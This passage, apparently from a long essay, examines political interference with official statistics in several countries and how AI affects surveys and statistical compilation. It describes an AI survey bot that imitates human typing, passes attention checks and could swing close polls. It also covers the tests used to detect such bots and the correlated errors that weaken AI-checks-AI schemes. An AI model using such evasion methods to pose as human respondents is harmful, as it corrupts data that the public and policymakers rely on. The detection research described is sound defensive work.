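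Height stops being informative even sooner. Well-nourished populations tend to follow much the same growth curves, so once children are healthy and have enough to eat, better schools or kinder neighbours won't make them much taller. Brainerd mentions that Americans are now 3 to 7 cm shorter than Germans, Swedes and several other Europeans. The gap may reflect something about American childhoods, but it isn't evidence that Swedes have better marriages. Doctors could also give healthy children growth hormone, which would raise the average height without improving anything else. Night-time lights could mislead for a different reason, because an economy run by machines might be brightly lit all night while most of its income went to a few owners.

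These measures are much better at detecting deprivation than at confirming flourishing. Suppose an observer gives even odds that people in a country are flourishing, and then learns whether its infant mortality is low. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Chance of a low rate if people are flourishing | Chance of a low rate if they aren't | Probability of flourishing after a low rate | Probability of flourishing after a high rate |
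|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary medicine | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Excellent AI medicine | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

With ordinary medicine, a low rate raises the probability of flourishing only from 0.50 to 0.62, while a high rate cuts it to 0.05. With excellent AI medicine, a high rate would still be a serious warning, but 97% of the countries where people weren't flourishing wouldn't have a high rate.

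## What protects official statistics from those in power, and what happens when it fails?

People learn most of what they know about their country's death rates, incomes and life satisfaction from official statistics, the figures that public agencies produce and publish under professional rules. Politicians, whom a bad figure can embarrass, fund these agencies and often choose their leaders. The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994. Under these principles, agencies should be impartial, choose their methods on professional grounds and keep individual answers confidential. The more detailed European Statistics Code of Practice, first adopted in 2005, makes the head of each national office solely responsible for methods and for the content and timing of releases. It also requires the law to bar dismissing the head for reasons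 that threaten this independence.

### What each rule prevents

A fixed term can protect the head of a statistical agency from being fired for publishing bad news, but how much it helps depends on who can end it early. American law gives the commissioner of labor statistics a term of four years "unless sooner removed", and doesn't require the president to give a reason for removal.

A release calendar stops ministers from choosing when to publish statistics. If an office announces in January that it will publish the poverty rate at 9.30 on 12 September, a minister who wants to delay it until after an election has to break a public promise. Brazil's COVID-19 figures lacked this protection. *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics* (Wolfers, 2026) recounts how Jair Bolsonaro's government moved the daily release to after the evening news, then removed the cumulative totals from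 public view. The government did not have to change any figures to limit what the public saw. Brazilian newspapers responded by adding up the states' figures, and a supreme court judge ordered the government to restore the totals within days.

Many governments see official figures before the public does. A minister with a day's notice can schedule a distracting announcement, leak the good parts or call the statisticians. Britain's Office for National Statistics ended early access to its own figures in 2017. Offices elsewhere limit it to a few people and a few hours.

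Published methods make it harder to change the rules after seeing the result. Suppose 14% of people are below the official poverty line, and lowering the line by 5% would cut that to 12%. Each figure could be correct for the line it uses. But if the office has published its line and has to announce changes in advance, anyone can see that the fall came from the new line.

The last protection is keeping the head of the agency out of the calculations. William Beach, whom Donald Trump chose to run the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in his first term, told The Dispatch that the bureau deliberately spreads the collection and analysis of jobs data among many people, and that the commissioner, a political appointee, has no role in it. Replacing the commissioner therefore doesn't change the figures. This works because dozens of employees each see part of the calculation and would notice tampering.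 Automation could remove that safeguard.

### The Soviet census of 1937

In December 1935 Stalin boasted that the Soviet population was growing by about three million a year. He had put the population at 168 million at the end of 1933, so by his own figures it should have reached about 177 million by the end of 1936. A one-night national census in January 1937 found 162 million.

Famine explained much of the gap. It had killed millions of people in 1932 and 1933 and reduced births. The 168 million figure had also been too high. The census had asked about religion too, and more than half of the adults who answered said they were believers, after two decades of official atheism. The government declared the census unscientific, locked away the results and executed several of the statisticians in charge. A new census in 1939 reported 170 million people, which was more acceptable to the government,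 but historians now think officials inflated that figure by a few million.

Foreign demographers could tell from the 1939 total that millions of people were missing, but they couldn't see the suppressed count. Researchers published its main results only around 1990, when the archives opened. None of the modern rules, such as release calendars, would have helped much, because a state that shoots its statisticians is unlikely to follow them. The failure was unusual because the census takers did their job and the regime had an accurate count that it refused to use.

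### Argentina's two inflation rates

Argentina's government falsified its inflation rate for almost nine years. In early 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistics institute. She had refused to tell Guillermo Moreno, the official responsible for domestic trade, which shops her staff visited. This confidentiality protected the index, because a minister who knows which shops are in the sample can pressure them to hold down a few prices, and the index will then fall even if the statisticians calculate it perfectly.

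The government had reasons to want a low official inflation rate. It owed bondholders more whenever the rate rose, and unions used the rate in wage negotiations.

Alberto Cavallo, an Argentine doctoral student at Harvard, found a way to check. From October 2007 his software visited the website of a large supermarket every day and recorded the price of each product. To build an index from these records, he

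1. followed each product by its code, so that he was always comparing the same carton of milk;
2. averaged the daily price changes within each category, such as dairy or cleaning products;
3. combined the categories using the official weights, which reflect how much households spend on each.

He did the same for Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. Between October 2007 and March 2011, Argentina's online index rose by about 20% a year and the official one by about 8%. Compounded over three years, prices would rise by 73% at the first rate and 26% at the second.

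The result is convincing because the online index stayed close to the official inflation rate in the other four countries. If leaving out things supermarkets don't sell, such as rent, bus fares and haircuts, had made the index exaggerate inflation, it would probably have done so there too. Several Argentine provinces also kept their own price indexes, which rose much faster than the national one.

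The false inflation rate distorted other statistics too, including the poverty rate. An official poverty line has to rise with prices, and if it rises too slowly, some poor families are no longer counted as poor. In 2013, Argentina's official poverty rate fell below 5%, while researchers at the country's Catholic University estimated that about a quarter of the population was poor. In 2016, under a new government, the rebuilt statistics institute reported a rate of 32%, partly because it also set the poverty line at a higher standard of living.

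Almost everyone in Argentina knew that something was wrong with the official figures. Employees of the statistics institute protested within weeks. In 2011 the government began fining economists who published their own estimates, so opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, read out an average of those estimates every month. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina, the first time it had censured any country over the quality of its data. Although the false figures were exposed within months, they continued until the government changed. A court convicted Moreno over the manipulation in 2024.

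### Greece prosecutes an accurate statistician

In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would be 12.5% of national income. The previous government had told the European authorities to expect 3.7%. The European Commission investigated and found that Greek officials had deliberately misreported figures. Greece then created a more independent statistical authority and in 2010 appointed Andreas Georgiou to run it. He had spent two decades at the International Monetary Fund.

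Georgiou applied the European accounting rules and got a deficit of 15.4%. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, accepted his figures without reservation, year after year. At home, politicians and some former colleagues accused him of inflating the deficit to justify austerity. Prosecutors pursued him for years on a charge of damaging the state, which courts repeatedly dropped and higher courts revived until it lapsed. In 2017 an appeal court gave him a two-year suspended sentence on a separate charge, for sending the deficit figure to Eurostat without first putting it to a vote of the authority's board.

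The European code makes the head of a statistics office solely responsible for such decisions, so Greece convicted Georgiou for following the code. If a board could vote on the deficit figure, it could vote to understate it. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that his trial had been unfair, because Greece's highest court had not explained why it wouldn't ask the EU's own court about the rules.

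Greece's deficit figures remained accurate, since Eurostat would have rejected false ones and the country's lenders were watching. The prosecution may have done more harm to later figures, in Greece and elsewhere, by showing other statisticians that they could be prosecuted for publishing unwelcome results.

### Turkey replaces the messenger

Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, has replaced the head of the country's statistical institute several times since 2019. In January 2022 he dismissed Sait Erdal Dinçer, less than a year after appointing him. Weeks earlier the institute had put annual inflation at 36%, the highest in nineteen years. The government presumably found that figure too high, although some critics said actual inflation was much higher.

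ENAG, a group of academics that publishes a rival index, put Turkey's inflation for 2022 at about 138%, against an official 64%. The Istanbul Chamber of Commerce, which has its own index for the city, got about 93%. If the chamber was nearly right, the official rate was too low and ENAG's was too high. The gap between ENAG's rate and the official one resembles Argentina's, but the evidence is weaker. Cavallo could show that his method matched honest figures in four other countries, whereas ENAG has no such record. In 2022 the institute also stopped publishing average prices for individual goods, which made its figures harder to check. The case against Turkey's official figures therefore remains unproved. Repeated dismissals don't show that anyone falsified a figure, but they give each new head of the institute good reason to worry about being dismissed too.

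### The United States since August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He wrote on social media that she had "faked" job figures before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris, and that the latest figures were "rigged" to make him look bad (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026, *The Value of Reliable Statistics*). As evidence he cited an earlier correction, in which the bureau found it had overstated job growth by about 818,000.

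The timing of the correction doesn't fit the accusation. The BLS announced the 818,000-job correction on 21 August 2024, the day before Harris accepted her party's nomination and more than two months before the election. An agency that wanted to help her would have waited until after the election. According to PolitiFact, Trump complained about the correction on the day it came out, so he knew about the timing.

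His administration later argued more generally that revisions so large must be a sign of manipulation. Horrigan (2025), who used to be in charge of the bureau's employment figures, replies in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning* that the size of the revisions is worrying because of what it implies about the economy, and that the bureau needs more money to improve its data. Revisions happen because some employers answer late. Suppose 70 firms out of 100 reply on time and have added two jobs each, so the first estimate for all 100 is 200 new jobs. The other 30 reply late, perhaps because firms in trouble are slower with their paperwork, and report that they lost three jobs each. The corrected total is 140 − 90, or 50, so the estimate has fallen by three-quarters without any manipulation.

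Trump's first choice to succeed McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had often criticised the bureau. Trump withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. He then chose Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the BLS in 2015 and was on leave to work for the White House's economic advisers. At his confirmation hearing in June 2026, Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce it in advance along with the research behind it. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August by 51 votes to 47 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). That single vote covered dozens of nominees, so the narrow margin is little guide to senators' views of him. Hours before the vote, the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those before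 McEntarfer's dismissal.

The bureau he took over was weaker. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, and that it had shrunk the sample behind its consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes. A government shutdown in late 2025 left the country without an unemployment rate for October, for the first time in the bureau's history. The administration also plans to strip about 50,000 federal employees of job protections. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that the plan will reach statisticians and make them easier to fire over disappointing figures. None of the classic safeguards deals with budgets and staffing. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* argues that losing researchers may hide the effects of recent cuts to food assistance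 and health coverage. The think tank opposes those cuts, but its point holds whether or not they are good policy, because ending the collection of hunger data can hide a rise in hunger without anyone falsifying a figure.

### A disputed report and a deleted ban

On 18 August 2026, the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, published *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis* (2026), a seven-page report. Trump said it proved that more than 24,000 non-citizens had voted illegally in the 2020 presidential election. The report named no author. A bureau employee told NPR that career staff had not done the work, and that the team included people from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that officials from Trump's first administration founded (*Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting*, 2026). A notice at the front of the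 report records a review of access to confidential data and its protection, but not of whether the conclusions are right.

The team had compared 128 million voter records with citizenship records. Such comparisons go wrong when two people share a name, or when a list still shows someone as a foreigner who has since become a citizen. If only one voter in 5,000 were wrongly matched, the comparison would produce 25,600 false cases, more than the report found. Real cases seem far rarer. O’Hara's *Dissecting the “Beginning Analysis” of Noncitizen Voting* mentions an audit of more than two million registrations in Utah that found one non-citizen, who had not voted. At that rate, 128 million records would contain about 64 non-citizens, so nearly all the matches would be mistakes. Utah may not be typical, but other states would need rates hundreds of times higher to account for the report's figure.

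Even if the figure were right, that many votes would not have changed the election result. The report alleges 1,100 such votes in Arizona, 400 in Georgia and 500 in Wisconsin, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Joe Biden won those states by 10,457, 11,779 and 20,682 votes. Trump still said the report showed that he had won. House Oversight Democrats (2026) demanded the report's withdrawal in a letter. It quotes Robert Santos, a former director of the Census Bureau, as saying that the bureau's scientific reputation would no longer be beyond reproach as long as the report stayed on its website.

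The day after the report appeared, the Commerce Department replaced its scientific integrity policy without announcing it. The old policy, from January 2025, required that findings not be suppressed, delayed or altered for political purposes. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) revealed on 31 August that the new policy omits this requirement. Wolfers, an economist, counted ten mentions of "inappropriate influence" and four of "political interference" in the old text, and none of either in the new one. The policy covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates national income. It doesn't cover the BLS, which is part of the Labor Department.

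The department did not answer NPR's questions about the change. Its new policy cites a May 2025 executive order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order's stated reasons are that public confidence in scientists has fallen and that most researchers believe science has a reproducibility crisis. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had been blunter, telling federal statisticians that independence was "nonsense" and that only accuracy mattered, according to Talking Points Memo's *New Jobs Report Shows Trump Can’t Control Data*.

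An official who holds back an accurate figure until after an election would clearly have broken the Department of Commerce's old policy, but might not break the new one, *Scientific Integrity* (2026). Wolfers writes that under the new rules, suppressing a finding for political reasons is "fine", which goes a little too far. The policy still prohibits fabrication and falsification, and it counts leaving out results as falsification if that makes the research record inaccurate. It also leaves other laws in force, and a separate federal rule still requires statistical agencies to keep their data free from undue influence. But enforcement is weak. Unless a bureau has its own procedure, one officer, who reports to the deputy secretary, decides whether to investigate a complaint, picks the five employees to investigate it and makes the final ruling. Complaints about the secretary's or deputy secretary's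 own staff go to the inspector general instead.

### Has anyone falsified an American figure?

No one has shown that any of the regular American statistics is false. Wolfers (2026), in *The Rules Changed. The Numbers Didn't*, says there is "absolutely no evidence" that the figures published so far are fake, apart from those in the report on non-citizen voters. Bloom and colleagues note that the administration has never presented evidence of manipulation at the BLS. Since McEntarfer's dismissal, the bureau has reported several months of job losses and a jump in inflation, which a politically controlled agency would have had reason to hide.

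The BLS has begun to face suspicion from the other side as well. When its figures for January 2026 were better than forecast, some observers accused it of flattering the president. Stay-At-Home Macro's *Trust in Numbers* found no evidence of this, and McEntarfer herself rejected the idea of interference.

Wolfers (2026), in *Why the BLS Guardrails Held — and the Census Bureau's Failed*, suggests that the BLS may have been lucky to have the right senator on the right committee when Trump nominated Antoni, and that the monthly jobs report gets more public attention than most of the Census Bureau's work. The kind of publication probably mattered too. The jobs report has a release calendar, a published method and decades of earlier figures to compare it with, so a sudden change would stand out. A one-off report on a new subject has none of these, so someone who wants to use an agency's good name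 to support a weak claim may find it easier to add a new publication than to tamper with an old one.

### How long it took to find out

| Case | How outsiders found out | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet census, 1937 | Researchers read the archives | About 50 years |
| Argentine inflation, 2007–2015 | Staff protested, then Cavallo compared online prices | Weeks to suspect it, a year or more to measure it |
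| Greek deficit, 2009 | A new government revised the forecast and the European Commission investigated | Months |
| Turkish inflation | Rival indexes disagree with the official one and with each other | Still unsettled |
| Census Bureau report, 2026 | Experts criticised it and an employee spoke to NPR | One day |
| Commerce Department policy, 2026 | A reporter compared the old and new texts | 12 days |

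The quick discoveries depended on people who could talk without risking their lives and on evidence that the government didn't control. Even for the deleted policy, Wolfers had to rely on an internet archive, because the department had taken the old text off its own website.

Some tests check the figures themselves for signs that they were made up. In many collections of economic data, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9, while people who make numbers up tend to spread the first digits too evenly. In 2011 Bernhard Rauch and colleagues applied the test to the accounts of EU countries and found that Greece's fitted the pattern worst. Greece's misreporting was already well known by then, so the result was more a check on the test than a discovery. Multiplying every number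 by the same amount preserves the pattern, so the test would miss a government that cut every figure by 60%.

### Do independent agencies produce better figures?

Lutnick's remark raises a fair question, because independence is only a means to accurate statistics. Stronger legal protection doesn't always go with better figures. Argentina's statistics institute operated under the same 1968 law while its figures were good, then false, then good again. American law lets the president dismiss the head of the BLS, yet the bureau has kept publishing figures he dislikes. Britain created a strong statistics watchdog by law in 2007, but in October 2023 the Office for National Statistics had to suspend its main employment estimates because too few people were answering the survey. Independence can prevent political distortion, but figures can also be wrong for other reasons.

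Comparing countries doesn't settle whether strong statistics laws work either, because the governments that pass them are often those least inclined to cheat, and their figures might be accurate without the laws. The evidence for transparency is somewhat better. James Alt, David Lassen and Joachim Wehner studied accounting tricks in EU budgets and found that governments used more of them before elections, mainly where budgets were hard for outsiders to inspect. Openness helps even where independence is weak, perhaps because outsiders can check the figures without having to trust the head of the agency.

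But accuracy can't replace independence in the way Lutnick suggests, because the public can't see whether a figure is accurate. Someone who reads that unemployment is 4% can't check it, so they have to judge whether the agency would have published 6% if that had been the true rate. Once a president has dismissed a commissioner over unfavorable figures, suspicion alone weakens favorable ones as evidence, just as it would weaken a high satisfaction score in the imagined country. Unfavorable figures become stronger evidence, because nobody suspects the agency of inventing them to please the president.

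People may still use official figures they distrust. Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia ran experiments in Argentina while the official rate understated inflation, and found that people who saw that rate changed their expectations. They mentally adjusted the rate upward, roughly as a Bayesian would. They could do this because they bought groceries every week and had a good idea of how far off the rate was. Hardly anyone has the experience to make a similar correction to a national suicide rate or an average life satisfaction score.

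Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the monetary value of trust in official statistics. They compared an index of economic policy uncertainty, based on counts of newspaper articles, in the weeks before and after McEntarfer's dismissal. The index rose sharply, and earlier research links such rises to lower output. They estimate the loss at roughly $20 billion and the benefit of preserving trust at about $25 for every dollar of the bureau's budget, which was $704 million that year. They acknowledge that the estimate is rough. A poor jobs report and new American tariffs came in the same days, and either could also have raised the index. Groshen, one of the team, used to run the bureau. Still, even if the dismissal caused only a tenth of the estimated loss, that amount would exceed the bureau's budget.

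## What happens when AI answers the surveys and compiles the figures?

Official figures are harder to tamper with when many people share the work of producing them, and AI is now taking over parts of that work. A statistic usually starts with people's answers to questions. Someone has to word the questions, sort the answers, allow for people who didn't reply, estimate a total and summarise the result. AI can help with all of these jobs, and it can also answer the questions itself. It can get the figure wrong without trying to deceive anyone.

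### AI that takes surveys

Researchers and pollsters often recruit people through websites that pay a dollar or two per survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that can take such surveys by itself. One part reads the web page and enters the answers, with pauses for reading, human-looking mouse movements and occasional typing errors. The other part, OpenAI's language model o4-mini, chooses the answers. For each survey, the model receives an invented person's age, race, education, income, home state and other details, and it keeps a record of that person's earlier answers.

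Surveys use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, and the program failed only 10 of 6,000. When the instructions were for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, it always typed 17. Some researchers set tasks that AI finds easy and most people can't do, such as quoting the Constitution exactly, but the program declined 97.7% of them. It also matched its answers to the education of the person it was posing as, getting 30% of state capitals right as someone who hadn't finished high school and 95.5% as someone with a postgraduate degree.

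Using AI to complete a survey cost about five cents, so a fraudster paid $1.50 per survey would keep nearly all of it. Others might submit fake responses to change the results. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses could have changed which candidate was ahead.

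Fake respondents have a harder time shifting an average satisfaction score than a poll of a close race. Suppose 1,000 real residents of the imagined country average 6.5. Adding 42 fakes who all answer 9 would raise the average to 6.6, but raising it to 8.0 would take 1,500 fakes, more than the number of real respondents. Fake respondents could easily create a small yearly improvement, but they are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

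### How common are the fakes?

Westwood showed that AI could pass the usual checks, but he did not show how often it takes surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a survey panel, where the company tracks each member's device and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, which is only partly fair, since he published the code that generates the answers but not the scripts that submit them. A bigger weakness in his study is that, to save time, he generated his test answers without the part of the program that imitates typing and mouse movements.

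Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who answered in person and on a range of AI agents. The most effective test flagged typing that was too fast, too even or had too few keystrokes. Another hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Together, the five best tests flagged 2.4% of the people and every agent that worked without human help except one, whose designer knew the tests.

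Zhang's team then used these tests on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6.0% on Prolific, not clearly different from the rate among people tested in person, to 41.0% on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed were probably people pasting in text. The exceptional agent was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned. Nobody could profit from it at that rate, but a government that wanted a particular result could still find it useful.

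Other estimates vary, partly because they count different things. Researchers at Prolific judged that AI had completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses across 12 platforms (bakodramane, 2026, *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics*). But *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, which suggests that many real people get help from a chatbot. And some apparent bots are people in other countries who speak little English and answer surveys for money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

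The platforms with low failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from signing up many agents at once. Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Official surveys are much less exposed to fake respondents, because statistical offices usually choose the addresses and nobody can volunteer. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes fake respondents as almost impossible in face-to-face interviews. But official surveys are moving online. The US Government Accountability Office reports that the household survey behind the unemployment rate is expected to get an online version in 2027, although a lack of money may delay it.

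A person who gets a genuine survey invitation could pass it to the AI adviser that already handles their paperwork. If Ruth's adviser answered for her, it might write 8 because she usually sounds cheerful, and it might be right. But the survey would then rely on the adviser to report how well its own advice had worked.

### Asking the questions and sorting the answers

American statistical agencies are experimenting with using AI to translate and design surveys, according to NISS's *AI Day for Federal Statistics 2026 Highlights Expanding Role of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A poor translation can shift a whole group's answers. If software translates "satisfied" as a word closer to "resigned", everyone who takes the survey in that language answers a different question. A human translator can make the same mistake, but a second translator might notice it, whereas a second copy of the same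 model probably won't.

AI could also conduct the interviews. That might shift people's ratings, as a switch to telephone interviews does, so a statistics office would need to run both methods together for a while to measure the difference. Britain is still running its old labour force survey alongside the new online-first one so that statisticians can compare them, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026).

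AI has most clearly saved work in coding, which means sorting written answers into categories. In the 2021 Canadian census, language software coded almost 7 million answers that the usual look-up system couldn't handle, mostly because of misspellings or unusual terms. APDU's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Official Statistics* (2026) estimates that this saved about $4 million and several weeks.

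Software tends to make the same mistake every time, whereas different clerks make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Suppose 30,000 people write "carer" as their occupation and a third of them look after relatives without pay. A program that codes them all as care workers would count 10,000 jobs that don't exist. If the office still employs clerks, they could find the problem by recoding a few hundred of the answers by hand.

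### Fewer people answer

Statistical offices have another reason to want AI: fewer people are answering their surveys. The Current Population Survey, which produces the American unemployment rate, had a response rate of 90% in 2013 and 82% in February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026). Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* reports that the rate had fallen to 64% by November 2025, the lowest in recent history. The response rate for Britain's Labour Force Survey was much lower, and fell from 39% in 2019 to 13% in 2023, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*.

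Low response does little harm if the people who don't answer are like those who do. Otherwise, the error in the average is

share who don't answer × difference between the two groups

Suppose people who answer a satisfaction survey average 7.0 and those who don't would have averaged 6.5. At the American response rate of 2013, the survey's average would be 0.05 too high. At a response rate of 64% it would be 0.18 too high, and at 25%, nearly 0.4. Statisticians can correct part of this error by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond, but only for differences they know about.

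Small groups disappear first. Unemployment figures for African American women are available for only about 30 states, according to the Center for American Progress.

Interviews are also expensive. In SIEPR's *The hidden backbone*, a 2026 podcast from Stanford, Erika McEntarfer recalls that when she ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it couldn't afford to interview the full sample for the Current Population Survey. Early in 2025 she was told to expect help with AI from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and prepared a list of projects. One was to have AI turn companies' records into survey answers, which the Census Bureau had already begun to try with some firms. (Software could misread the records, for example by counting contractors as employees.) Instead, she says, a member of DOGE told her they wanted to fire all the statisticians and replace them with AI. She replied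 that she didn't think this was possible but was willing to hear how it would work. She got a blank stare and a complaint that she wasn't cooperating.

This is her account, and she has reason to be bitter, since Trump later fired her. But her argument doesn't depend on that account. She thinks existing records can replace some questions, such as those about wages, which people dislike answering. No record shows whether someone at home is looking for work, so somebody has to ask. Somebody also has to ask about satisfaction, because tax records show what Ruth earns but not how she feels about it.

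She also says that after her dismissal, the bureau's staff announced they would walk out if the data became untrustworthy. If AI replaced the staff, the figures would lose that protection.

Britain's experience suggests that survey response rates can recover without replacing human respondents with AI. The response rate of its Labour Force Survey had recovered to 25.1% by early 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026).

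### Can a model stand in for missing people?

Statistical offices already fill some gaps with estimates. ONS's dataset for early 2026 covers 80,078 people, of whom 68,845 were interviewed. ONS filled in likely answers for the other 14%, a practice called imputation.

A language model could fill far more gaps. The office would describe the age, income and town of each person missing from the survey, and ask the model how satisfied such a person would be. At Westwood's five cents per survey, 1,000 simulated residents would cost $50.

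Some tests of this idea have gone well. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* cites one in which models reproduced the patterns of answers in many subgroups, and another in which they matched people's answers about as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. But in the second study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues first interviewed each participant for two hours, so the method still required interviews.

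The results are worse when models are given less information. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a comparison in which models' answers differed substantially from the polled opinions of 60 American demographic groups. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly. *Simulating Public Opinion* argues that demographic facts reveal too little about a person, and adds attitudes and moral values to its own simulated people. An office would have to ask real people about these.

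Simulated people also vary too little. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that when ChatGPT answered as people from a real American election survey, its answers were close to theirs on average but varied less. The same prompt also produced different results a few months later, so an apparent change in national happiness could come from a software update. Westwood's program had a similar weakness, though he wasn't trying to reproduce a whole population. None of his 300 simulated people said they neither favoured nor opposed an American strike on a democracy, whereas about a fifth of real people had given that answer in an earlier survey.

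For a well-being survey, the missing variation matters most among the unhappiest people and in small groups. Suppose 2% of a country belongs to a minority whose members average 4.0, and a model assigns them the national figure of 6.5. The national average would be only 0.05 too high, so nobody would notice, but the statistics would no longer show that the minority is much less happy than the rest of the country.

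A more basic problem is that a model has no information about events after its training. If a town's main employer closed last month, residents' answers could reflect that, but the model would give the same score as if the employer were still open. Its score would therefore be no evidence of whether the closure had happened (a likelihood ratio of 1). Simulating more residents wouldn't help, because the model would still have no information about the closure.

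### The surveys that lost their American funding

Estimates most often have to replace observations in poor countries, where many deaths are never registered. For four decades the United States was the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which have covered over 90 lower- and middle-income countries roughly every five years. Interviewers ask women about the children they have had, including any who have died. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* notes that the results also provided an independent check on official records. If a hospital relabels an infant's death, the mother's answers to an interviewer can still reveal it.

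Early in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) Program, due to run until 2029, which halted more than two dozen surveys, according to Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*. Much of the programme has survived. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026) reports that the Gates Foundation gave $39 million and Bloomberg Philanthropies $4 million. By May 2026 the programme had released six new datasets in six months, and 15 surveys were under way. The archive is still free, but the DHS Program says it no longer has staff to support its user forum or training materials. The Gates grant ends in 2028, and nobody has found a permanent replacement.

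Much of what the world knows about the poorest countries comes from these surveys. They supplied 57% of the data on deaths of children under five and 48% of the data on adult deaths that the United Nations used for the least developed countries in its 2024 population estimates. In some countries they account for 80% to 90% of all the data.

If the surveys stop, AI could still estimate child mortality from older surveys, data from neighbouring countries and satellite images. American agencies are already testing AI for a different purpose, projecting employment, according to NISS. But such estimates depend on past relationships still holding, a concern Lucas raised about economic policy. The administration cancelled nearly half of its aid agency's multiyear awards at about the same time. A model trained on data from years when American money supported clinics might predict that child deaths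 would keep falling even after they had begun to rise, and there would be fewer interviewers to detect the change.

The programme is developing AI tools, including one that writes reports. Its developers trained it on 40 years of national reports, leaving out Lesotho's, and it then drafted all 16 chapters of the Lesotho report with 86% accuracy. If that means one statement in seven was wrong, the draft would still help a statistician who can check it against the tables, but it would be a poor guide for a minister who reads only the summary.

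### Ten observers who count as one

An office might try to catch such errors by having several AI systems compile the same figure. Agreement between them is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose n observers estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average estimate is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

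With r = 0 this is σ²/n, as usual for independent observers. In general, the group is therefore worth this many independent observers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten observers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are only as informative as 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent observers. A million of them would be equivalent to 1.25, because the number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. If each observer was typically wrong by half a point on the satisfaction scale, the average of ten independent observers would typically be wrong by 0.16, while the average of these ten would typically be wrong by 0.45. Even 0.45 is too low if they share a bias, because averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction.

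Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for AI systems that compile statistics, but it has been measured on a simpler task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

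People don't judge independently of one another either. Kohli estimated that ten human judges were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. The comparison favours people, because their answers also defined which answers counted as correct.

Buying the checking software from a different company helps less than one might expect. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each paired models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily be more independent.

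Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much this matters when one AI checks another. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

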